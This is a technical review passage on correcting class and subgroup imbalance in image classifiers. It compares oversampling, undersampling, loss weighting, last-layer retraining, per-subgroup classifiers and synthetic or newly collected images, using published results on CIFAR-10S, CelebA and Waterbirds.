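With 19 copies of the B image, the boundary is at 1.71 when s is 5, at 1.85 when s is 10 and at 1.99 when s is 100. The copies help class B at first, but their effect shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. This happens slowly, because in a linear classifier s grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps, so doubling s means roughly squaring the number of steps.

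The argument assumes that the training data is separable, meaning that the model can classify every training image correctly, and that training continues long after it does so. It also assumes no regularisation, which is any restraint that keeps a network from fitting its training set too closely. The most common kind, L2 regularisation or weight decay, penalises large internal numbers, so it stops s from growing. If s stopped at 5, the 19 copies would keep the boundary at 1.71. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) adds that the step size must be small enough.

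### Tests on real networks

Earlier work had proved that linear classifiers approach the maximum-margin boundary, and Byrd and Lipton (2018) asked in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* whether deep networks do the same. They trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 training images of each, and multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

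They then removed part of one class and weighted the loss to compensate, but the network still favoured the larger class. These experiments weighted the loss instead of repeating images, but both methods have the same expected gradient, so the result is also relevant to oversampling.

L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the toy case, because dropout does not penalise large internal numbers. A larger network, a ResNet, also kept some effect after 1,000 epochs, but lost it when Byrd and Lipton removed its batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. They could not explain exactly why. Wang and colleagues used weight decay on CIFAR-10S, and ResNet-18 normally includes batch normalisation. The effect of oversampling there should therefore have weakened without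 vanishing, which is consistent with their small gain.

Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, using weights of up to 128 and three runs per setting. The differences between the weighted networks disappeared by about epoch 230. When one class was actually rarer, weighting did not correct the imbalance, with or without L2 regularisation. The benefit of L2 regularisation is therefore less certain for unbalanced data.

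Later papers extended the theory beyond linear classifiers. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why the effect of importance weighting fades. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) contains a theorem about networks whose output quadruples when all their parameters double. In these networks, positive importance weights do not change the maximum-margin problem that training approaches. But they can change the path training takes and, if several solutions have the same margin, which one it reaches.

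How much this matters in practice depends on how long training lasts. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) points out that the pull towards the maximum margin appears very late, even in linear models. Hill and colleagues saw this when they retrained only the last layer of several networks, a linear classifier, without regularisation. After ten times the usual number of steps, the classifier still had not reached the maximum-margin solution. The toy case therefore shows the direction in which long training drifts, but a typical training run probably stops well before reaching that solution.

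If the effect of oversampling only faded, an oversampled network would perform no worse than one trained without oversampling. In some experiments it performed worse, and fading cannot explain those results.

### Losses on variants of CIFAR-10S

Wang and colleagues' oversampled network scored 89.1% on CIFAR-10S with random crops and flips, but 79.2% ± 0.8 without them. They attributed the drop to overfitting. However, removing augmentation usually lowers the accuracy of ordinary networks too, and they did not report an ordinary network trained without crops and flips. If one had also scored about 79%, the repeated images would have done no harm, so the ten-point drop doesn't show how much they hurt accuracy.

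The researchers' other variants are a fairer test because oversampling and ordinary training use the same augmentation. These variants keep the 95–5 skew but replace the grayscale images with other kinds. One mixes CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet images of the same classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Images in the second subgroup | Ordinary training | Oversampling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped to the central 28 by 28 pixels | 89.2% | 90.1% | +0.9 |
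| Half resolution | 85.6% | 85.4% | −0.2 |
| Quarter resolution | 73.7% | 72.7% | −1.0 |
| From ImageNet | 79.4% | 78.6% | −0.8 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the ImageNet result to the network overfitting the few ImageNet images in the five classes that came mostly from CIFAR-10. This is plausible, since a network can learn less about blurred or unfamiliar images from the common ones and has to rely more on the 250 rare ones. But the evidence is limited, because both ImageNet scores have a margin of ±0.4, so their ranges just touch, and the scores are averages over all cells, which do not show where the accuracy was lost.

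The researchers then replaced oversampling with a milder weighting formula by Cui and colleagues, and accuracy returned to 79.2%. The formula gives each image in a cell of n images a weight of (1 − β) ÷ (1 − βⁿ), where β is between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues chose β = 0.9 using a validation set. At that value, βⁿ is practically zero for both 250 and 4,750 images, so every image gets a weight of 0.1. The setting chosen on the validation set therefore amounted to ordinary training with no balancing, which would explain why accuracy matched the ordinary score.

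### Collapse in long training

The most direct evidence that repetition does harm over time comes from *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. Its experiments fine-tuned large networks pretrained on ImageNet, mainly ConvNeXt-V2 Base with 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA with crops and flips. They compared ordinary training with three ways of balancing the classes: oversampling, loss weighting, and discarding images from the larger class until the classes were equal. Each method had three runs without early stopping, and training on CelebA lasted about three times as many steps as usual.

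On CelebA, worst-group accuracy with either oversampling or loss weighting collapsed during training until it was no better than with ordinary training. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the 1,387 blond men. Balancing by class draws each of them about 3.4 times per epoch, or about 67 times over the 20 epochs, compared with about 12 times for each non-blond person. A rare image in CIFAR-10S is drawn far more often, 2,000 times, so the number of repeats alone can't predict the damage. The network's size and pretraining may matter too, although accuracy collapsed in the same way with a smaller ResNet and a Swin Transformer.

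Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. This helps explain why Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned their settings and stopping epoch carefully, found that balanced draws improved worst-group accuracy on the same data. In their curves, worst-group accuracy with balanced draws peaks early and then declines. The best cell-balanced run on CelebA stopped at about epoch 6 of 60, while the best ordinary run stopped at about epoch 40.

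They also trained without early stopping and with only weak weight decay. Averaged over their two image and two text datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with cell-balanced draws, 9.4 with ordinary training and 6.5 with class-balanced draws. Since ordinary training lost 9.4 points without oversampling, most of the 12-point loss can't be due to repetition. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points when they discarded examples to balance the cells.

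An artificial example in the same paper shows how the decline can happen. A linear classifier had one misleading feature, one reliable feature and 1,200 noise features. With ordinary training, it used the misleading feature for the common cells and memorised the rare examples by their noise. With cell-balanced draws, it relied on the reliable feature at first, but its worst-group accuracy fell as training continued. A network that has memorised a blond man's photograph may likewise have learned little about blond men in general.

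#### Discarding images and mixture balancing

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, discarding images from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA but harmed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The difference comes from the group sizes within that class. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, but only 184 of the landbirds appear against water. Cutting the landbirds to 1,113 at random leaves about 56 of those 184. The larger class in CelebA, people who aren't blond, has no small group because it contains nearly as many men as women. Discarding images from it keeps every blond man and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%.

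The paper's remedy, mixture balancing, combines the two methods. It first discards random images from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2 to 1, and then oversamples the smaller class until the two are balanced. On Waterbirds, a 2 to 1 ratio keeps 2,226 landbirds, about 111 of them against water. Each waterbird is then drawn twice as often as each remaining landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often with oversampling alone.

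| Dataset | Best method on the validation set | Worst-group accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mixture balancing at 2 to 1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | Discarding images | 74.1% |

On Waterbirds, oversampling alone scored 79.9% and the mixture scored only 1.2 points higher, with three runs each. On CelebA, the mixture greatly reduced the collapse but did not beat discarding. Changing only the sampling probabilities, without discarding any images first, did worse than the mixture. The ratio has to be chosen on a validation set, but this may not require attribute labels, because choosing by worst-class accuracy led to the same method and ratio as choosing by worst-cell accuracy.

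The CelebA score is lower than the 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues got from ordinary training on the same task. They used a different network, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that careful tuning can matter as much as the choice of balancing method.

#### Later results

Balancing by cell does not prevent the collapse either. Hill and colleagues oversampled to balance the cells when training a ResNet-50 on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy still fell dramatically during training. Loss weighting had the same problem. Discarding images worked well on Waterbirds when it balanced cells instead of classes. This still cuts the 184 landbirds against water to 56, the size of the smallest cell, but every other cell is also cut to 56, so none is rarer than another.

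The damage may also be partly reversible. Hill and colleagues took a CelebA network that had done very poorly after training with class weights and retrained only its last layer on a class-balanced set of held-out images. Its worst-group accuracy rose to about that of the best balancing method. This suggests that long training had mostly harmed how the network combined its features into a decision, and that the features were still useful.

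Memorising rare images is not always a fault. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested a penalty that suppresses memorisation on a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. In larger classes, the penalty sometimes improved accuracy. The experiment covered rare classes, not rare cells, but it is still a reason not to treat perfect training accuracy on rare images as a problem by itself.

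### Evidence that oversampling need not overfit

Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) found no sign that oversampling caused overfitting in convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, which scan an image for local patterns. In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, they made some classes rare in three image sets and compared several remedies. Oversampling was the best method in almost every test on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

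They tested for overfitting on a CIFAR-10 set with five classes of 5,000 images and five of 100. The gap between training and test accuracy did not widen during training with oversampling. The networks trained without data augmentation for 70,000 steps on batches of 256 images, so oversampling showed each rare image about 17,900 times, compared with about 700 times in ordinary training. This is strong evidence that repeating an image thousands of times does not always make a network worse.

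However, the networks also had dropout in three places and a weight decay of 0.001, twice the value Wang and colleagues used, to protect against overfitting. Buda and colleagues also trained each CIFAR-10 network eight times, twice at each of four step sizes, and kept the one with the best test score. Choosing by test score can hide unstable runs and makes the results look better than they would on new images.

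Buda and colleagues also studied a different problem. In their data, whole classes were rare, so no attribute could stand in for the class. A network trained on CelebA can classify most images correctly by using gender and then memorise the blond men, but their networks had no such shortcut. An average over all classes can also hide a decline in one small cell, which is where the CelebA collapse occurred.

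Their ImageNet results are less favourable to oversampling. The score is an AUC averaged over the 1,000 classes, where 100 is perfect. Each method in the last row has three runs.

| Rare classes | Images per rare class | Images per common class | Ordinary training | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.41 | 99.35 |
| 800 | 20 | 1,000 | 96.31 | 95.06 |
| 900 | 10 | 1,000 | 90.05 to 90.74 | 88.17 to 88.39 |

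The loss from oversampling in the last row looks real, because the ordinary scores varied by only 0.7 points between runs and the oversampled ones by 0.2, and the two ranges are well apart. Buda and colleagues warned that differences of one or two points might be chance, but they based this on undersampling, whose scores varied by more than four points. Repetition was also most extreme in the last row, where each rare image came up about 8,200 times, even with random crops and mirror images. They rightly add that they had not tuned the training settings for such a small set, so part of the loss may have another cause.

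### Warning signs and safeguards

The most useful way to detect this overfitting is to plot training and validation accuracy in each cell after every epoch. When a rare cell is overfitted, its training accuracy is nearly perfect while its validation accuracy falls. Average accuracy barely changes. For example, only 180 of the 19,962 CelebA test images show blond men, so if accuracy on them fell from 80% to 40%, average accuracy would drop by less than 0.4 percentage points.

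**Early stopping** has the best support on CelebA. It selects the network from the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This is less reliable when the rare groups have few validation images. CelebA's validation set has 182 images of blond men, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about ±5 points, and one good epoch may be luck. A peak that lasts several epochs or recurs in several runs is more trustworthy.

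Regularisation slows both the fading of the effect of balancing and the memorising of rare images. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that weight decay preserves the effect better than dropout does. The amount needs tuning. Idrissi and colleagues' best cell-balanced run on CelebA used a weight decay of 0.1, 1,000 times the value in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. Byrd and Lipton objected that the strength of the balancing then depends on a setting that seems unrelated to it. In the toy case, stopping s at 5 or at 10 gives two different boundaries for the same 19 copies.

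*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes an alternative from earlier research, which changes the loss so that rare images must lie farther from the boundary. If the B image had to be twice as far from the boundary as the nearest A image, the boundary would settle at 1.67 no matter how long training lasted.

Augmentation makes exact copies rarer, so networks trained on oversampled data should use it. But crops and flips can't supply the variety that repeated images lack, and the networks that collapsed on CelebA were trained with both.

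**Capped weights** limit how much more often a rare image appears than a common one. The table shows different caps for CIFAR-10S, where full balancing requires rare images to appear 19 times as often as common ones. The prior odds are the odds that a colour image belongs to a given colour-heavy class rather than a grayscale-heavy one.

| Draws of a rare image per draw of a common one | Prior odds that remain | Effective size of a class of 5,000 |
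|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 19 to 1 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 3.8 to 1 | 3,270 |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 1,770 |
| 19 (full balance) | 1 to 1 | 950 |

A cap of 5 removes most of the skew in the odds and keeps about two thirds of the effective sample size, but it is less clear whether this trade-off is worthwhile. On MNIST, with common classes 1,000 times as large as rare ones, Buda and colleagues found that full oversampling always beat partial oversampling. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* also found milder drawing odds less effective than mixture balancing. The cap is therefore best chosen by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, with ordinary training and full balance among the options.

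## Other ways to rebalance the images already held

An engineer can balance a training set without new photographs by discarding images from common subgroups instead of repeating images from rare ones. Other methods keep every image and either balance only the final stage of training, give each subgroup its own classifier, or add synthetic images. These methods differ mainly in how many images need attribute labels and how much of the original data they use for training.

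### Undersampling

Undersampling starts from the same cell counts as oversampling. The engineer counts the images in the smallest cell, keeps that many random images from every cell, and trains on them with the ordinary loss. Idrissi et al. and Hill et al. each drew this subset once, before training, so the network never trained on the other images.

Discarding images until all groups are the same size can remove most of a training set. In CelebA's hair-colour task, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images, so cutting all four groups to that size keeps 5,548 of the 162,770 training images, or 3.4%. Doing the same on Waterbirds keeps 224 of 4,795.

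Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that the small set left by undersampling can still produce the better classifier. They trained 10-layer networks of different widths on CelebA, first weighting the loss by cell. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the images in its worst cell. Wider networks fitted the training set perfectly, but their worst-cell error rose above 60%. With undersampling, wider networks instead did better on the worst cell.

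| Network and method | Training images | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, loss weighting | 162,770 | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Wide, undersampling | 5,548 | 11.1% | 15.1% |

A ten-point lead probably overstates undersampling's advantage over a well-tuned network, because strong regularisation or early stopping can keep balancing effective even when the network is large. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned regularisation and early stopping for every method, undersampling beat cell-balanced oversampling in worst-group accuracy by only 1.3 points on CelebA and 1.5 on Waterbirds, about as much as results varied between runs.

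Undersampling has clearer practical advantages. It depends far less on regularisation and early stopping, and an epoch took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for cell-balanced oversampling. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying it first.

### Why discarding images can help

A large network can fit a training image by using a pattern that many images share or by memorising quirks of that image. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training tends towards the solution that requires the least memorising. Suppose 9,500 training images follow a link between attribute and class, 500 break it, and an object's shape alone gives the wrong class for 10% of images. The table shows how many images the network would have to memorise under each strategy.

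| Training set | Relying on the attribute | Relying on shape |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 follow the link, 500 break it | 500 | 1,000 |
| 500 follow the link, 500 break it | 500 | 100 |

On the full set, relying on the attribute produces fewer training errors than relying on shape, but after undersampling it produces more. Loss weighting doesn't change these counts, because it neither adds nor removes images.

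Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers, but the proof requires at least 2,000 images that follow the link for each one that breaks it, compared with 19 in CIFAR-10S. In their simulations, which are closer to practice, the largest models had a worst-group error of about 55% at a ratio of 9 to 1, while the best small model had 28.5%. Larger models no longer did worse when the groups were equal in size, or when the attribute was harder to read than the true feature.

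In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) give a different explanation. Long training tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which depends only on the images nearest to it. A larger sample contains more extreme images, so the larger class pushes the boundary towards the smaller one.

In a simple example, one measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The common class has 4,750 images centred at −4, and the rare class has 250 centred at 4. The highest measurement in the common class is typically about 3.5 above its centre, at −0.5, and the lowest in the rare class about 2.7 below its centre, at 1.3. The boundary falls halfway between them, at 0.4, although the fairest boundary is at 0. With 250 images in each class, the boundary averages 0. The shift raises the error rate on the rare class from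 0.003% to 0.016%. Both rates are very low because the theory assumes classes that barely overlap.

The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class were instead spread evenly from 1 below its centre to 1 above, both samples would reach almost to the edge. The boundary would then shift by only about 0.004, and discarding images would not help.

When the classes are equal in size but the cells within them are not, the extreme images tilt the boundary towards the attribute instead of shifting it. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that the classifier can end up as if the rare cells did not exist, provided the common cells reach farther than the rare ones by more than the distance between the two attribute values. For cells of 4,750 and 250 images, the difference in reach is about 0.9 standard deviations, so the theorem covers only attributes whose values lie closer together than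 that. Colour and grayscale are much easier to tell apart, so the memorising argument is a better fit for CIFAR-10S.

#### When the smallest cell is tiny

Undersampling discards information that oversampling keeps. In a CIFAR-10S class, undersampling leaves 500 images, while repeating or weighting images to balance the subgroups gives an effective sample size of 950.

The 224 Waterbirds images were enough for a network pretrained on ImageNet. Undersampling is riskier for a network trained from scratch, which has to learn general visual features from the images that remain. Each extra attribute also divides the data into smaller cells, and a single cell of ten images would limit every other cell to ten. In such cases, the mixture balancing described earlier is a compromise.

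### Simple balancing against more complex methods

Idrissi and colleagues also compared balancing with two more elaborate methods. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, gives each cell a weight and raises it while that cell's loss is high. Just Train Twice needs no attribute labels on the training images. It trains a network briefly, collects the images it misclassifies, and trains a new network with those images shown several times as often. The assumption is that the first network relies on the attribute, so its mistakes are mostly images that break the usual link between attribute and class.

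The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last two columns are averages over two image and two text datasets. For the last column, the researchers chose the settings and stopping epoch by average validation accuracy, which needs no attribute labels.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | All four datasets | All four, no validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
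| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class-balanced draws | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Cell-balanced draws | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Undersampling by cell | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Group DRO has the highest overall average because of one text dataset, MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and no other method exceeded 69.6%. The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the misleading clue is a negation such as "no" or "never". Only about 7% of the training examples contain one. Undersampling discards more than 95% of the data, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a limited clue. On the two image datasets, undersampling and group DRO are practically tied.

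Attribute labels helped more on validation images than on training images. Class-balanced draws, which use attribute labels only for validation, reached 76.2%, while undersampling, the best method with labels only on the training images, reached 68.4%. Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing settings because it barely reflects the rare cells. An engineer who can get only a limited number of attribute labels should therefore label the validation set first.

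### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network turns a list of features, 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50, into a score for each class. Last-layer retraining leaves the features alone and changes how the network combines them:

1. Train the whole network on the full, unbalanced training set.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one and train it on held-out images, balanced by cell.

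The method assumes that the network has learned features of both the object and the attribute, and that its only error is giving the attribute too much weight. It needs attribute labels only for the held-out images, and training a single layer takes little compute.

Chaudhuri and colleagues used this method to test their theory, balancing the images for the last layer by undersampling.

| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
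|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 89% | 63% |
| Waterbirds | Last layer retrained | 93% | 88% |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 95% | 36% |
| CelebA | Last layer retrained | 91% | 83% |

The 47-point gain on CelebA is partly due to a weak starting point, since Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from well-tuned ordinary training. The final 83% is close to what they got by balancing the training of the whole network.

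Chaudhuri and colleagues then compressed the 2,048 features into four numbers that kept about 99% of their variation. The retrained layer still scored 89% on Waterbirds and 83% on CelebA. The new layer therefore has little left to learn, which helps explain why a few hundred images can be enough. Plots of the strongest feature on Waterbirds showed long tails, as the theory requires. But the experiment does not show that the tails caused the gain, because the memorising argument predicts the same improvement.

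#### Why it works

Earlier research had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point. Common cells would determine where that point lies. The features of held-out images would not have collapsed, so a new last layer trained on them might find a fairer boundary between the classes.

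Their measurements did not support this. The features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The distance from a cell's nearest held-out image to the boundary also predicted accuracy in that cell poorly, with correlations of about 0.3 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA.

They then varied the ratio of rare to common images between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When the two sets had the same ratio, the methods scored about equally well. Their worst-group accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds. The evidence is weaker on CelebA, where the five correlations averaged about 0.75 and one was only 0.35.

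This accounts for several apparent successes with unbalanced held-out data. Researchers usually take the held-out images for Waterbirds from its validation set, which is better balanced than its training set. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, trains the last layer without attribute labels and gives more weight to images that the first network got wrong. The weight is proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the network gave the correct class and γ is a setting. If γ is 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Since the mistakes come disproportionately from rare cells, the weights partly balance the cells.

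#### How to balance the held-out set

The choice of balancing method matters for the last layer too. On CelebA, undersampling the held-out set by cell consistently beat oversampling it or weighting the loss, regardless of how the first network had been trained. Hill and colleagues used half of CelebA's validation set, which contains about 91 blond men. They are the smallest of the four cells, so undersampling leaves roughly 364 images.

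Balancing the held-out set by class alone repaired the damaged CelebA network described earlier, but balancing by cell gave consistently higher worst-group accuracy, so a few hundred attribute labels are worth having.

Last-layer retraining is most useful when an engineer already has a trained network, has attribute labels for only a few images, or has seen worst-group accuracy collapse with oversampling. It can't add features the network never learned. Hill and colleagues note that there is still no substantial theoretical explanation of why ordinary training learns the useful features alongside the misleading ones.

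### A separate classifier for each subgroup

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of giving the network attribute information during training instead of balancing how images are sampled. Both need an attribute label on every training image.

One option is a joint classifier, which predicts the class and the subgroup together. On CIFAR-10S it chooses among twenty answers, such as "colour cat" and "grayscale cat", instead of ten. The researchers corrected for the skew by dividing each probability by that combination's share of the training set, which is 0.095 for a common combination and 0.005 for a rare one. Suppose the network gives a picture a probability of 0.60 for colour cat, which is common, and 0.05 for colour dog, which is rare. Dividing gives 6.3 and 10, so colour dog now scores higher. The classifier then adds the colour and grayscale scores for each class and predicts the class with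 the highest total. This method reached a mean accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 88.5% for ordinary training and 87.3% for the joint classifier without the division.

The other design shares one network between two ten-way classifiers, one for colour pictures and one for grayscale. Each training picture updates the shared layers and the classifier for its subgroup, so the network learns features from all 50,000 pictures. Neither classifier has to learn the boundary between a colour cat and a grayscale cat.

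The result depends on how the two classifiers are combined. Using only the classifier that matches the test picture gave 88.9%, even after correcting for the skew. That classifier was trained on 250 pictures each for five of its ten classes. Adding the raw scores of both classifiers, before converting them to probabilities, gave 92.0%.

Adding scores removes the effect of the attribute on the prior odds. Suppose cats are mostly in colour and dogs mostly in grayscale, and both classifiers read shape equally well. The difference between the cat score and the dog score is then

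colour classifier: evidence from shape + ln 19

grayscale classifier: evidence from shape − ln 19

sum: 2 × evidence from shape

The two priors cancel exactly because the skew in CIFAR-10S is symmetrical. In data without this symmetry, a constant remains, but it is the same for every picture, so the attribute still does not shift the odds. The network can classify a test picture without its attribute label because it always adds both scores.

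The bias score also fits this explanation, falling to 0.004, compared with 0.066 for oversampling. Model size alone does not explain the gain in accuracy, since averaging five ordinary networks, with 55.9 million parameters in all, reached only 90.0%. Even at 92.0%, the separate classifiers did not fully correct the problem, because on colour pictures they scored 92.4%, below the 93.0% of a network trained only on grayscale pictures.

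Separate classifiers also did best when Wang and colleagues replaced the grayscale pictures with other kinds.

| Second subgroup | Oversampling | Joint classifier | Separate classifiers, scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 89.1% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| Central crop | 90.1% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| Half resolution | 85.4% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Quarter resolution | 72.7% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet pictures | 78.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% |

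The lead over oversampling was largest, at 7.2 points, for pictures at quarter resolution, where oversampling had done worse than ordinary training.

On CelebA, where oversampling did best, separate classifiers for men and women still improved on ordinary training for 24 of the 34 labels. The gains were larger for more skewed labels, with a correlation of 0.71, and every label with a skew above 80% improved. With milder skew, the harm from training each classifier on fewer examples sometimes outweighed the benefit of separating them. The method of combining the classifiers also mattered, as using only the one for the person's known sex gave a weighted average precision of 73.8, below the 74.7 of ordinary training.

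Separate classifiers are therefore a better choice than oversampling when the skew is extreme or the subgroups look very different.

### Synthetic images

Unlike a copy, a realistic synthetic image might show a pose or background that the training set lacks. Two papers from 2026, neither of which tests images, reach different conclusions about whether synthetic examples help.

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, analyse full balancing, which adds synthetic examples until every cell is as large as the largest. They measure fairness by the equal opportunity gap, the difference between two subgroups in the share of truly positive cases that the classifier finds. Under their assumptions, full balancing narrows the gap by an amount that grows with the original imbalance, minus a penalty proportional to the square root of the generator's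 error.

With more data and a better generator, the gap approaches that of a classifier trained on balanced real data. That classifier may still have a gap, because equal numbers do not make the subgroups equally easy to classify. Ma and colleagues therefore propose choosing the amount of synthetic data separately for each cell. Their procedure, ACASA, starts with no synthetic data and tries changing one cell's amount at a time. It tests each change on real validation data and keeps the one that narrows the gap most without lowering average accuracy by more than a set limit.

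The test used simulated data with fifteen measurements per example, equal-sized test cells and 200 runs. SMOTE, the generator in the table, creates a new example by taking a point between two real ones from the same cell.

| Method | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Full balancing by weighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
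| ACASA by weighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

Choosing the amounts adaptively narrowed the gap more than switching from weights to synthetic examples did. ACASA again left a smaller gap than full balancing on a real dataset of criminal records, where the task was to predict reoffending and the subgroups were men and women.

Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, are much more sceptical. They argue that the usual check on synthetic data is circular, because it tests whether the nearest real example belongs to the rare class, and that example is often one of the two the generator used to make the new point. They instead generate from one half of the data and check against the other. On a diabetes dataset, 30 of 91 methods passed the usual check and none passed the stricter one.

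Their main argument is that synthetic examples are redundant when the classes are easy to separate, because an ordinary classifier already succeeds, and that many are "invalid" when the classes overlap, because they fall where the common class is more likely. Across the 91 methods, the typical gain in F1 score over simple alternatives, such as class weights or a different decision threshold, was less than 0.01. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Most methods also made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

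Hassanat and colleagues call an example invalid if the common class is more likely, given the example's features and the class proportions where the classifier will be used. Real rare examples also failed this test, at rates from 18% to 84% across six datasets. This definition limits what the argument implies for subgroup imbalance. In CIFAR-10S, a real colour picture of a dog could fail because colour pictures are usually of cats. The engineer wants the network to ignore that link, so the training set needs such pictures.

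The papers agree that if a generator perfectly reproduces the distribution of the existing data and adds nothing else, it has the same average effect as weighting. Any advantage must come from filling gaps in a small sample or from outside information, and an imperfect generator also adds errors. But the papers disagree about how often the advantage appears in practice. Ma and colleagues found that SMOTE beat weighting in their simulations, even on a measure that does not depend on the decision threshold. Hassanat and colleagues found almost no improvement on such measures across real datasets, including with deep generators.

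It is uncertain how much of either result applies to photographs. SMOTE on raw pixels is a poor model for image generation because a point between two photographs would be a double exposure. The stricter validity test is also hard to apply to images. It could not rank methods reliably on a dataset with 100 examples and 589 measurements, and a rare CIFAR-10S cell has 250 pictures of 3,072 numbers each. An image generator trained on millions of other pictures could supply the outside information that both papers treat as a possible source of real gains.

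An engineer who tries generated images should judge them by accuracy in each cell on real test images held out from the generator. The comparison should include undersampling and last-layer retraining as well as ordinary training. Otherwise, a gain from balancing the cells could be mistaken for evidence that the generated images are good.

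## Collecting new images and how many are needed

Apart from synthetic images, every fix described so far reuses images the engineer already has. New photographs can add variety that copies lack, such as different cats, faces and lighting. Collecting them costs money and raises consent and legal questions, so it helps to estimate beforehand how many are needed and of which subgroups.

### The same gap filled with photographs or copies

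CIFAR-10S has ten cells of 4,750 images and ten of 250. Balancing it by collection requires 4,500 new images for each rare cell, or 45,000 in total, which raises the training set from 50,000 to 95,000. Oversampling with 95,000 draws per epoch repeats existing images from the rare cells instead of adding 45,000 new ones. Either way, each cell supplies about 4,750 images per epoch, the prior odds go from 19 to 1 to even, and an epoch takes the same amount of computation.

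After collection, each class has 9,500 different pictures and an effective sample size of 9,500, compared with 5,000 different pictures and an effective sample size of 950 after oversampling. The tenfold difference in effective sample size applies to the precision of an average, but the difference in a network's accuracy is much smaller.

In this artificial case, half of the 45,000 pictures take almost no work to produce. The colour-heavy classes lack grayscale pictures, which an engineer can make by converting colour ones, although they would show the same subjects. The grayscale-heavy classes need real colour photographs. With photographs of people, neither subgroup's pictures can be converted this easily into the other's.

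### Comparisons that researchers have measured

Wang and colleagues did not train a network on a balanced version of CIFAR-10S, but their reference networks give a rough idea of how far oversampling falls short. On colour test pictures, the oversampled network scored 89.2%, which is 3.8 points below the network trained only on grayscale pictures and 5.9 points below the one trained only on colour pictures. Oversampling therefore did not fully break the link between colour and class. New pictures should break it more thoroughly, because 4,750 different exceptions are harder to memorise than 250.

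Oversampling works much better when the skew is milder. Jung and colleagues used an 80–20 split, with 1,000 pictures in each rare cell, and sampled equally from all cells. The largest gap between a class's colour and grayscale accuracy fell from 31.3 points to 7.1, the average gap fell from 15.6 to 3.3, and overall accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.7%. Balancing that set by collecting images would take 30,000 new pictures, while oversampling removed more than three quarters of each gap without any.

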